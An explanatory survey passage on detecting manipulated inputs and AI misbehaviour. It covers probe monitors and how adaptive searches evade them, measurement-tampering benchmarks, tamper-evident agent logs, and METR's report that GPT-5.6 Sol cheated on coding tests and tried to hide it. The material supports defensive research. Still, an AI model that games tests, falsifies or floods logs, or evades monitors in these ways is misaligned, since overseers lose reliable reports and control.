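This failure occurs because the probe averages its scores over all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that each score 10, and every harmless token scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags the prompt, but adding the same request to 900,000 harmless tokens gives an average of about −1, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

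Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms in long texts. Suppose each harmless token has a one in ten million chance of producing a misleadingly high score. If these errors are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has almost a 9% chance.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They compared it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they asked directly whether each prompt was an attack:

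| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Automated red-teaming attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe trained on long prompts as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
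| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The selected probe handled long prompts almost as well as a probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages. The miss rates partly reflect the threshold, since Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

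The red-teaming attacks in the table came from a language model that rewrote harmful requests to avoid detection. In an early version, this attacker received feedback after each attempt, including whether the attempt had got past the monitor. That worked no better than making the same number of independent first attempts, so the final test used single attempts. This makes it a weak test against adaptive attacks, yet the selected probe still missed more than four in ten of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

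The results support using probes for inexpensive screening. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent only uncertain prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini products.

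### Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier

Anthropic has tested a similar combination against human attackers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 from jailbreaks seeking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from the model's layers while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, made by fine-tuning the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the whole exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

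$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, if the probe scores a suspicious exchange at 1 and the classifier scores it at −5, the combined score is −1.7, so a low classifier score can outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score. If the classifier instead scores it at 5, the combined score is 2.8.

The probe adds very little computation because the protected model produces the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

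The probe also makes different mistakes from a text classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, its scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues had trained all of these detectors on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. This is more encouraging than the earlier results on similar models sharing mistakes. However, the attacks were fixed, and the researchers chose the weights for combining scores using the same exchanges they used to measure the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

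They then ran the system for a month on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. An earlier version with two text classifiers had sent about 10% to its second stage and cost about eight times as much.

Human red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find jailbreaks of the new system that would work on eight target questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. No jailbreak worked on all eight. Against an older system without a probe, red-teamers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one. This comparison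 alone is therefore modest evidence of an improvement.

These attackers were adaptive in that they could change their approach after a failure, but an automated search that can read the probe's score would be a different test. The obvious aim of such a search would be to keep the score below the threshold, because the classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe passes on. Experts working outside the reward programme did find jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the earlier version, which used two text classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

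### How a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 blocked no attacked prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search to modify harmful prompts to get past two linear probes, which were among the seven safeguards they placed around Vicuna-7B. The better probe, which read a middle layer, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933. It blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts in their original form, but none of the 300 modified by the search.

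Both findings can hold because AUROC measures performance only on the inputs tested, which here were unmodified. The attacked prompts found by the search scored 66.4 points lower than the originals on average. The probe blocked any prompt that scored above −5.2, but the highest score among the attacked prompts was −10.5, so it blocked none of them.

An invented example shows how such a shift affects the AUROC. Suppose three harmful prompts score 20, 30 and 40, and three harmless ones score −30, −20 and −10. Every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. If an attack lowers each harmful score by 66.4, the new scores are −46.4, −36.4 and −26.4. A harmful prompt now scores above a harmless one in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUROC falls to 0.11, although the probe and the harmless prompts have not changed.

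Dividing the shift by the length of $w$ converts it to a distance. For the probe with $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, a drop of 66.4 points is a movement of $66.4/5$, or about 13 units, more than three times the margin of 4. A high AUROC means that two groups of inputs are well separated, but it doesn't measure how far an attacker can move an input from one group towards the other.

The figure of zero partly reflects the search method, because the search had access to the probe and selected only prompts that the probe would let through. More importantly, the search found such a prompt for every request in all three runs. These prompts obtained harmful answers in 73% of attempts, almost the same as the 74% when the model had no safeguard.

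One reason may be that the probe had partly learned to recognise a prompt's subject or style. It distinguished two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.792. The other probe, which read an earlier layer, separated these collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.866 against 0.643). Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which were unfamiliar and resembled the harmful ones in subject. An attacker may be able to change a prompt's subject or style while still making the same request.

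The middle-layer probe appeared to do much better on Llama 2, where it blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway. Without any safeguard on Llama 2, the search obtained a harmful answer to only one of those 48 requests.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the systems and the attackers were different. The Vicuna probe read one layer of a small model and judged only the prompt. Anthropic's probe reads many layers and follows the answer as the model writes it, and a disguised request may become easier to recognise once the model starts to answer it. Anthropic's system also has a second detector, and its attackers were people, whereas the attack on the Vicuna probe was a search that checked every candidate against the probe. But the Vicuna result shows that a high AUROC on unmodified prompts is no reason to expect a probe to withstand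 such a search.

### Probes for planted instructions

Several recent studies trained probes on planted text, which is closer to the problem a payment monitor faces. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of agents that save notes for later use, compared several types of probe on six open models and reported AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.99 for separating planted text from clean text. Moving the planted text from the end of the material to a random position changed the AUROC by less than 0.005, so the probes were not simply relying on its position. These figures come from fixed attacks.

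Adaptive attacks gave much less consistent results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), which tested probes that read a model's activations during the first few tokens of its response. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack in two adaptive tests but only 65% of attacks chosen to minimise its score. On a Mistral model, a probe trained for one kind of attack caught none of the adaptive variants. In another test, the Llama probe failed to distinguish attacks from harmless inputs and stopped them all.

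The most direct comparison between a probe and a text classifier comes from *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026). On a set that included harmless texts chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks, a probe on one layer of the model achieved an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a ready-made classifier that read the text. The researchers then gave an attacker full access to the model and the probe. The attacker looked for text that would lower the probe's score while the model still obeyed the planted instruction. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, the miss rates were:

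| Detector | Ordinary planted instruction | Attack adapted to the probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe | 0% | 52.5% |
| Text classifier | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The adapted attack worked against the probe but barely affected the text classifier. This supports combining the two, as Anthropic did. If their misses were independent, both would miss only $0.525 \times 0.40$, or 21%, of the adapted attacks. Raising an alarm whenever either detector does would also increase the false alarm rate to almost 10%. However, the attacker in this test tried to evade only the probe, and one who knew about both detectors could look for text that evades both. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* therefore recommends the probe as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a defence on its own.

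## What if the monitored AI itself shapes the evidence?

Outsiders planted or forged most of the manipulated inputs described so far. A monitored AI often has easier access to the evidence, because it produces much of that evidence while doing its job. For example, a coding agent may have permission to edit both a program and its tests. If it cannot fix the program, it can change the tests so that they pass. This is measurement tampering, which means making the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving it. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, since training that rewards passed tests will reinforce whatever behaviour passes them.

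### The diamond in the vault

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses short computer programs to illustrate the problem. In each program, a vault is a list that starts with an object called a diamond in it. Two characters, a protector and a robber, run a few lines of code that can add objects, remove them or alter the vault itself. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

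Now suppose the code removes the diamond but also alters the functions that report on it:

| What the code does | Shine | Hardness | Description | Is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| Removes the diamond and alters one report | Yes | No | No | No |
| Removes the diamond and alters all three reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

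The first and last rows have identical measurements, so no rule that reads only the measurements can distinguish them.

Agreement between measurements is good evidence when their errors are independent. If three such measurements each wrongly indicate a diamond 5% of the time, all three will be wrong together in about one case in 8,000. But if one actor can alter all three, that actor can make them all wrong at once. The five thermometers in one tank had the same weakness. A fourth measurement of the vault would help only if the code could not alter it.

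### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had a related problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

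Sol passed some of the tasks by cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it took advantage of flaws in the test setup, got hold of solutions it was not supposed to see, and attempted to hide what it had done. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts, as the magazine R&D World reported:

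| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---:|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

In a hypothetical test of ten long tasks, a model completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is four out of six, or 67%.

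Discarding them removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimate of over 270 hours was far outside the range the tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

All three also depend on METR recognising the cheating. If Sol cheated without METR noticing, that attempt counts as a success in every row of the table. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a task, and a monitor without that access might miss more. OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

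### A test for telling real successes from fake ones

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built a benchmark to test whether a detector could recognise tampering that no measurement reveals. The detector learns from two sets of examples.

In the trusted set, people understand the situation well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements are correct. A developer might have such examples from an early stage of training, when an AI still imitates human demonstrations. The untrusted set covers harder situations in which tampering sometimes happens. The detector receives the measurements for these examples but not the true outcomes, which the researchers keep for scoring.

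An untrusted example with all measurements positive can be a real success or a fake one. The benchmark's main score is the detector's AUROC for ranking real successes above fake ones. Examples with a negative measurement don't count towards the score, because the measurement has already revealed a problem.

The benchmark has four datasets. The first contains the vault programs, in eight versions with 25,000 training examples each. The second contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. In the stories, an auditor consults the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some of them, the AI plans to deceive the auditor. GPT-4 also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be there.

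The third dataset, which Roger and colleagues call very artificial, involves rewriting texts. A list of conditions determines which features the rewritten text should gain, such as expressions of joy or a reference to a film. The detector must determine whether the last condition on the list held. The measurements check for the features that this condition would have added, but other conditions can add similar features.

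In the fourth dataset, the outcome is a correct computer function and the measurements are its test results. For example, a function that should add two numbers might instead double the first. It would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but return 2 for 1 + 5. This is a fake success even though nobody has altered the tests.

### Learning from tampering that partly failed

The detector has no labelled examples of successful tampering, so Roger and colleagues looked for information in failed attempts. Someone who tries to fool three measurements may fool only one or two, as in the third row of the vault table. In the vault, measurements rarely disagree in this way without tampering.

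They first trained a language model to read each example and predict its measurements. To predict them accurately, the model has to process whatever the code does to the vault and its reports. They then trained a probe on the model's representations, with the label

$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all measurements agree,} \\ 0 & \text{if they disagree.} \end{cases}$$

The probe was trained on the trusted examples, which all have $z = 1$, and the untrusted examples with disagreeing measurements, which have $z = 0$. The training set excluded untrusted examples with agreeing measurements, since these might be real or fake. The trained probe then scored the untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive. A low score meant that the model represented the example much like a case of partly failed tampering.

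Roger and colleagues tried three other techniques. The first trains a probe to separate trusted successes from all untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes will look stranger than real ones. The second removes the direction in the representation that encodes whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on what remains. The third, exclusion fine-tuning, leaves some untrusted examples out of part of training, so the model has less opportunity to connect signs of tampering with a positive result.

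They compared these techniques with simple baselines, such as training a model on the trusted set alone. As an upper reference point, they trained a probe on the true outcomes, which a real overseer would not have.

| Dataset | Accuracy of predicting single measurements (AUROC) | Result for the detection techniques |
|---|---:|---|
| Vault | 0.97 | All four beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | 0.92 | The probe for partly failed tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
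| Rewritten texts | 0.84 | The same probe clearly beat the baselines, but not the probe trained on true outcomes |
| Computer functions | 0.77 | No technique beat the baselines |

The middle column measures how well the underlying model predicted the measurements, not how well tampering was detected. Detection was least successful where these predictions were worst, perhaps because a model that cannot predict test results has not computed whether the function is correct.

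Roger and colleagues describe the vault result inconsistently, writing in one place that the four techniques come close to the probe trained on true outcomes and in another that none of them does. In the stories, some baselines had an AUROC well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The trusted stories were simpler, and a rule that worked on them tended to reverse the ranking on the others.

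The best technique treats disagreement between measurements as a sign of tampering. Disagreement isn't good evidence of tampering in the computer functions, because code with an honest mistake often passes some tests and fails others. The same is true of the rewritten texts, where measurements can disagree by chance. Developers using this technique should therefore choose measurements that would almost never disagree without tampering.

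### When the AI learns to leave fewer traces

Nothing in the benchmark was trained to evade detection. Roger and colleagues themselves created the differences between measurements and outcomes, and they kept the datasets fixed. They expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases of tampering.

If a developer penalised an AI whenever its measurements disagreed, the AI might stop tampering or might tamper more thoroughly. If it tampered more thoroughly, fewer attempts would partly fail, and the probe would have few examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce examples of partial tampering by hand, or that developers could train a model to tamper in an environment where tampering does no harm.

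The technique may also confuse protection with tampering. Suppose an outsider tries to alter the vault's reports and the AI prevents it. The outcome is good, but the code shows signs of interference with the measurements, much like those the AI's own tampering would leave. The test set excluded vault programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. Real systems would produce such cases, and a detector could raise false alarms on them.

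### Flagging unusual internal processing

A model that predicts the vault's measurements can reach the same answer in different ways. When the diamond is there, the model might infer its presence once and derive all three positive measurements from that. When someone has altered the reports, the model has to derive each positive measurement from a different alteration. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses this difference to flag outputs that a model reached by unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look normal and nobody knows what the unusual process is.

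The detectors based on distance from clean data, described in the previous section, are one way of doing this. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many of them in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The two methods often lead to the same answer, so the answer alone may not reveal which one the model used.

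The detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names and were tested on hard questions with unfamiliar names from both groups. Johnston and colleagues added these names because the original test used only Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that the prompt did not mention Alice. With more names, detection was at least as hard on almost every task, and much harder on many.

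The best detector on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.94, but the best on Llama had only 0.79. These results come from the easier of two settings, in which the detector had access to the unlabelled test questions before scoring them. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every subject except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

Combining the detectors would probably not have helped much, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The scores of two detectors that measure distance differently had a correlation of 0.97. Some of the tasks also changed in ways the researchers had not intended. In one of them, the correct answer to every easy Alice question was "true" and the correct answer to every hard one was "false", so an honest answer to a hard question was unusual too. Johnston and colleagues conclude that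 these methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses require better detectors and tests.

### Shaking the model to see what its answers share

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that tests whether an answer depends on the same parts of the model as answers known to be normal. Instead of examining the model's representations, it uses influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model.

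The method makes many copies of the model, each with small changes to its parameters. For each copy, it computes the loss on the original model's answer, which is higher when the copy assigns that answer a lower probability. If two answers depend on the same internal process, damage to that process should raise the loss on both.

Suppose the losses on a trusted example are 1, 2, 3 and 4 across four altered versions. A new input with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 rises in step with it, and the correlation is 0.99. Another input has losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2, and its correlation with the trusted example is 0. The first answer probably comes from a normal process, while the second looks suspicious. The full score averages the correlation over all $n$ trusted examples:

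$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_i),$$

where $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for the new input and $\ell_i$ the list for trusted example $i$. A low score raises an alarm.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a developer or intruder trains into a model and that a particular trigger activates. They used backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that develop deceptive reasoning by themselves. Their main language model was Gemma 2 2B, and the results for three kinds of backdoor were:

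| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four detectors that read representations | Influence method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple trigger, fully learned | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Trigger that depends on the user's profession | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the backdoor in its representations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All the figures are AUROCs. The last row is the most interesting for monitoring an AI that might conceal something, because training penalised the model for representations that a Mahalanobis detector found unusual. However, the training did not teach the model to evade the influence method. A model trained against that method might learn to make its hidden behaviour depend on the same parameters as its normal behaviour.

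The method also separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly in an arithmetic test. But the test used the original version with one name for each role, which Johnston and colleagues had found easier for other detectors. The trusted and test questions were also equally difficult, so this doesn't contradict the weaker results on harder questions and unfamiliar names.

Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, the influence method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the detectors that read representations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking 10,000 actions a day would occupy about three H100s full time. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their own only on suspicious cases. This would lose some of the advantage if a model could evade the faster detector.

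The method also needs access to the model's parameters and a set of examples that the model processed normally. A correct answer doesn't show that the processing was normal, because a model can also reach one by an abnormal process. When 5% of the trusted examples in an image test contained the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC of the averaged score fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

Neither study used the four measurement-tampering datasets. The studies provide evidence that detectors can sometimes recognise a second way of reaching an answer, but they don't show how well detectors would recognise an AI that had altered its own tests.

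### Records that an AI cannot silently rewrite

A different defence is to preserve what happened before the AI has a chance to change the record. A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fixed-length code, and finding two texts with the same code is practically impossible. Each entry in the log gets a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash:

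$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\; \text{entry}_i).$$

Here is a hash chain for a coding agent that edits its own tests and later changes the log to hide the edits. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones, and the chain starts from $h_0 = 0000$.

| $i$ | Original entry | Original $h_i$ | Entry after the change | Recomputed $h_i$ |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the task | 7c1e | Agent opens the task | 7c1e |
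| 2 | Agent edits the test file | b405 | Agent edits the program | e813 |
| 3 | All tests pass | 29fa | All tests pass | 51d7 |

If the agent changes only the text of entry 2, an auditor who computes $H(\text{7c1e}, \text{entry}_2)$ will get e813, while the log still contains b405. The agent could replace b405 with e813, but then the third hash would no longer match, because it depends on the second.

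An agent with full access to the log can recompute both hashes, and the altered log will then pass every internal check. To detect the change, an auditor needs a copy of the original log's latest hash, 29fa, stored where the agent cannot write. The altered log ends in 51d7, which doesn't match the copy, so the auditor knows the log has changed. The copy is one short code however long the log is, and it protects only the entries that existed when the copy was made.

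### What it costs to protect an agent's log

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built such a log for AI agents. For each action, the log records what the agent proposed, which safety checks ran, whether a person approved, what command ran and what changed, among other things. The recorder groups events into batches of, say, 100 and combines the hashes of each batch into one. It then publishes a 32-byte code on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. An auditor can check one event against this code without seeing the contents of the others.

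Researchers changed, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone revealed every reordering but missed a changed or deleted final entry, since no later hash depends on it. With the batch hashes added, the checks caught all the tampering and raised no false alarms. Detecting a fork, in which someone keeps two complete versions of the history and shows them to different people, required outside copies. Each version is valid by itself, but only one matches the published code.

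Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. A log of 100,000 events would therefore occupy about 51 megabytes. Publishing the codes costs more if the company does it often, but infrequent publication leaves recent events unprotected for longer:

| Events per batch | Longest wait for protection, at one event a second | Publishing cost for 100,000 events |
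|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

These prices are projections for a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. On Ethereum itself, batches of 100 would cost $6,885. Most of the tests used simulated agent activity, and only 38 events came from real coding agents.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that storage that prevents records from being overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits, and that two companies can use a timestamping service if they agree on one in advance. The researchers think the main advantage of a public blockchain is in disputes between organisations that have not agreed on who should keep the outside copy. They did not test their system against these alternatives.

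In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports on eleven ordinary tools for tracing what agents do, based on documentation he read in June 2026. None made changes to stored records cryptographically detectable. His experimental system, also called NovaFabric, packages the record of an agent's whole run with a digital signature and an independent timestamp. Its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried.

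Sealing worked better than capturing everything. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and tool call through one common interface, but its completeness score averaged only 0.65 out of 1 over ten scenarios because it did not yet capture some kinds of events. In a test with 314 machines, the component that receives records lost none of them, but it handled at most about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds.

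### A sealed record can still be false

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody changed an entry after it was sealed, but the entry may have been false when it was written. If the coding agent writes its own log and falsely records "Agent edits the program" from the start, the hashes will be valid and the outside copy will match. Similarly, a hash chain over the vault's measurements would preserve three false readings.

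Whoever controls the recorder or its signing key can produce false records that pass every check. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that a dishonest key holder could do this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that once an intruder controls the agent's computer, their log can protect only the older entries, and new ones may be false. The recorder and key for a monitored AI should therefore be on a machine the AI cannot control.

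Omissions are equally hard to detect. If an action bypasses the recorder, the hash chain has no entry to protect. NovaFabric also drops or summarises events when its local storage is full, so that recording never stops the agent from working. This is reasonable for an ordinary business application, but an agent that could flood the recorder with harmless events might create a gap just when it does something harmful. A company could instead make risky actions wait until the recorder confirms it has stored them, but work would then stop whenever the recorder failed.

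Having the receiving service keep a record reduces dependence on the agent's own account of what it did. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a related system, Notarized Agents, in which the service that receives a request signs a receipt and adds it to a public log. If a payment agent omits a transfer from its log, the bank's receipt will still show it. The mail gateway in the opening example has the same advantage. But a receipt covers only what reached that service, so the bank can confirm that the agent sent 4,000 euros to an account, but not whether the company owed the money.

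## How hard is detection in principle, and how should a detector be tested?

Without an independent record, such as a bank's receipt, a company has to rely on detectors that examine the suspect input itself. Several such detectors did well on the attacks in their original tests but badly against attacks designed to evade them. Researchers saw this pattern as early as 2017, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it for adversarial examples.

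### Ten detectors re-tested in 2017

By 2017, researchers had largely failed to build image classifiers that labelled adversarial examples correctly, so some tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten of these detectors on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using attackers with three levels of knowledge. An unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and tries only to fool the classifier. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector. A fully informed attacker has the detector and all its parameters.

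Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors with a stronger attack than the original tests had used. Six were significantly less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. One had caught 99% of older, simpler attacks, but it caught 81% of the stronger ones, with false alarms on 28% of clean photographs.

The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five of the detectors made the attacker's task no harder, measured by how much the image had to change. Three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. The results for two of the detectors on handwritten digits show how much the attacker's knowledge mattered:

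| Detector | Unaware attacker | Partly informed attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra label for attacks | Detector caught 98.5% | 98% of attacks succeeded | 100% succeeded |
| Check that the label stays stable when parts of the network randomly switch off | Detector caught 75% | 90% succeeded, or 98% with larger changes | 98% succeeded |

The stability check was the best of the ten detectors. On photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although people still could not see them. The detector caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first fully informed attack, but a different attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a moderately strong detector.

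Another detector worked on digits because the border of a genuine digit image is almost always completely black, and the attacks usually left faint traces there. The black border is a peculiarity of that dataset, and the difference between genuine and attacked images disappeared on photographs.

Re-tests of language-model monitors in 2025 and 2026 have followed the same pattern. For example, *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors became substantially less reliable when the monitored agent knew about them.

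### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proves that anyone with a reliable detector could, in principle, use it to build a reliable classifier. This is a reason to doubt strong claims about a detector even before anyone has attacked it.

A system that combines a classifier with a detector either labels each image or rejects it. Let $x$ be a clean image with the correct label $y$. The system is reliable on $x$ up to $\varepsilon$ if it returns $y$ for $x$ and, for every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either returns $y$ or rejects the image. The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything.

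Tramèr uses $f$ to construct a classifier $g$ that has to answer every time. Given an image $\hat{x}$, which someone may have altered, $g$ works in two steps:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return its label. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search will then find something, because the clean image $x$ is within range and $f$ accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted point $x'$ first, but that point cannot be far from $x$ either:

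$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The system $f$ returns either the correct label or a rejection for any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. It did not reject $x'$, so the label it returned for $x'$ must be $y$. A label returned in step 1 is correct for the same reason.

Suppose the clean image is at 0 on a number line, $\varepsilon$ is 8, and an attacker moves the image to 4, where $f$ rejects it. The search then covers 0 to 8. If the first accepted point is 7, its label is right, because 7 is within 8 of the clean image. If the attacker had moved the image to 5, the search would have covered 1 to 9, and $f$ might have accepted the point at 9 with a wrong label. The guarantee for $g$ therefore extends only half as far as the guarantee for $f$. The five thermometers likewise allowed twice as many false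 readings to be detected as corrected. Tramèr compares his construction to the decoding of error-correcting codes.

Conversely, given a classifier that is reliable up to $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a detector that rejects an image if the classifier gives any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it a different label. If an attacker moves an image by up to $\varepsilon$, some point lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both the original and the altered version. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the image. However, this detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

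### Why an impractical search still matters

Nobody could run the search in step 2. A small colour photograph has 3,072 brightness values. If each can move by up to 4 levels out of 255 in either direction, it can take nine values, so there are $9^{3072}$ images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Faster search methods exist, but they can miss the accepted point.

Tramèr argues that such a classifier would still be surprising. It needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Robust training can already reach 100% accuracy on the training images, even under attack, but it does much worse on new images. The constructed classifier does its enormous computation only when it labels an image, and researchers know of no way to use such computation to improve robustness. This is a judgement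 about plausibility, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

If the judgement is right, readers can check each claim about detection against the accuracy of the best classifiers on changes half as large. For example, a claim that a system correctly handles 90% of small photographs, by labelling or rejecting them, for changes of up to 8 brightness levels implies a classifier that labels 90% correctly for changes of up to 4. The best classifier at the time managed about 79%.

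Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. Some papers gave only error rates, so he added the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the share of images a detector fails on. For one detector, the reported rates were at most 20%, 19% and 5%, so it would fail on at most 44% of images and handle at least 56%. The implied classifier would also handle at least 56%, at a distance where the best result was 10%. The sum may count some images twice, so the detector's implied success rate could be higher than 56%.

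Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table includes two of these 12 claims and one of the two plausible ones. "Total" distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Images and largest change | Handled correctly, as claimed | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small photographs, total distance 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
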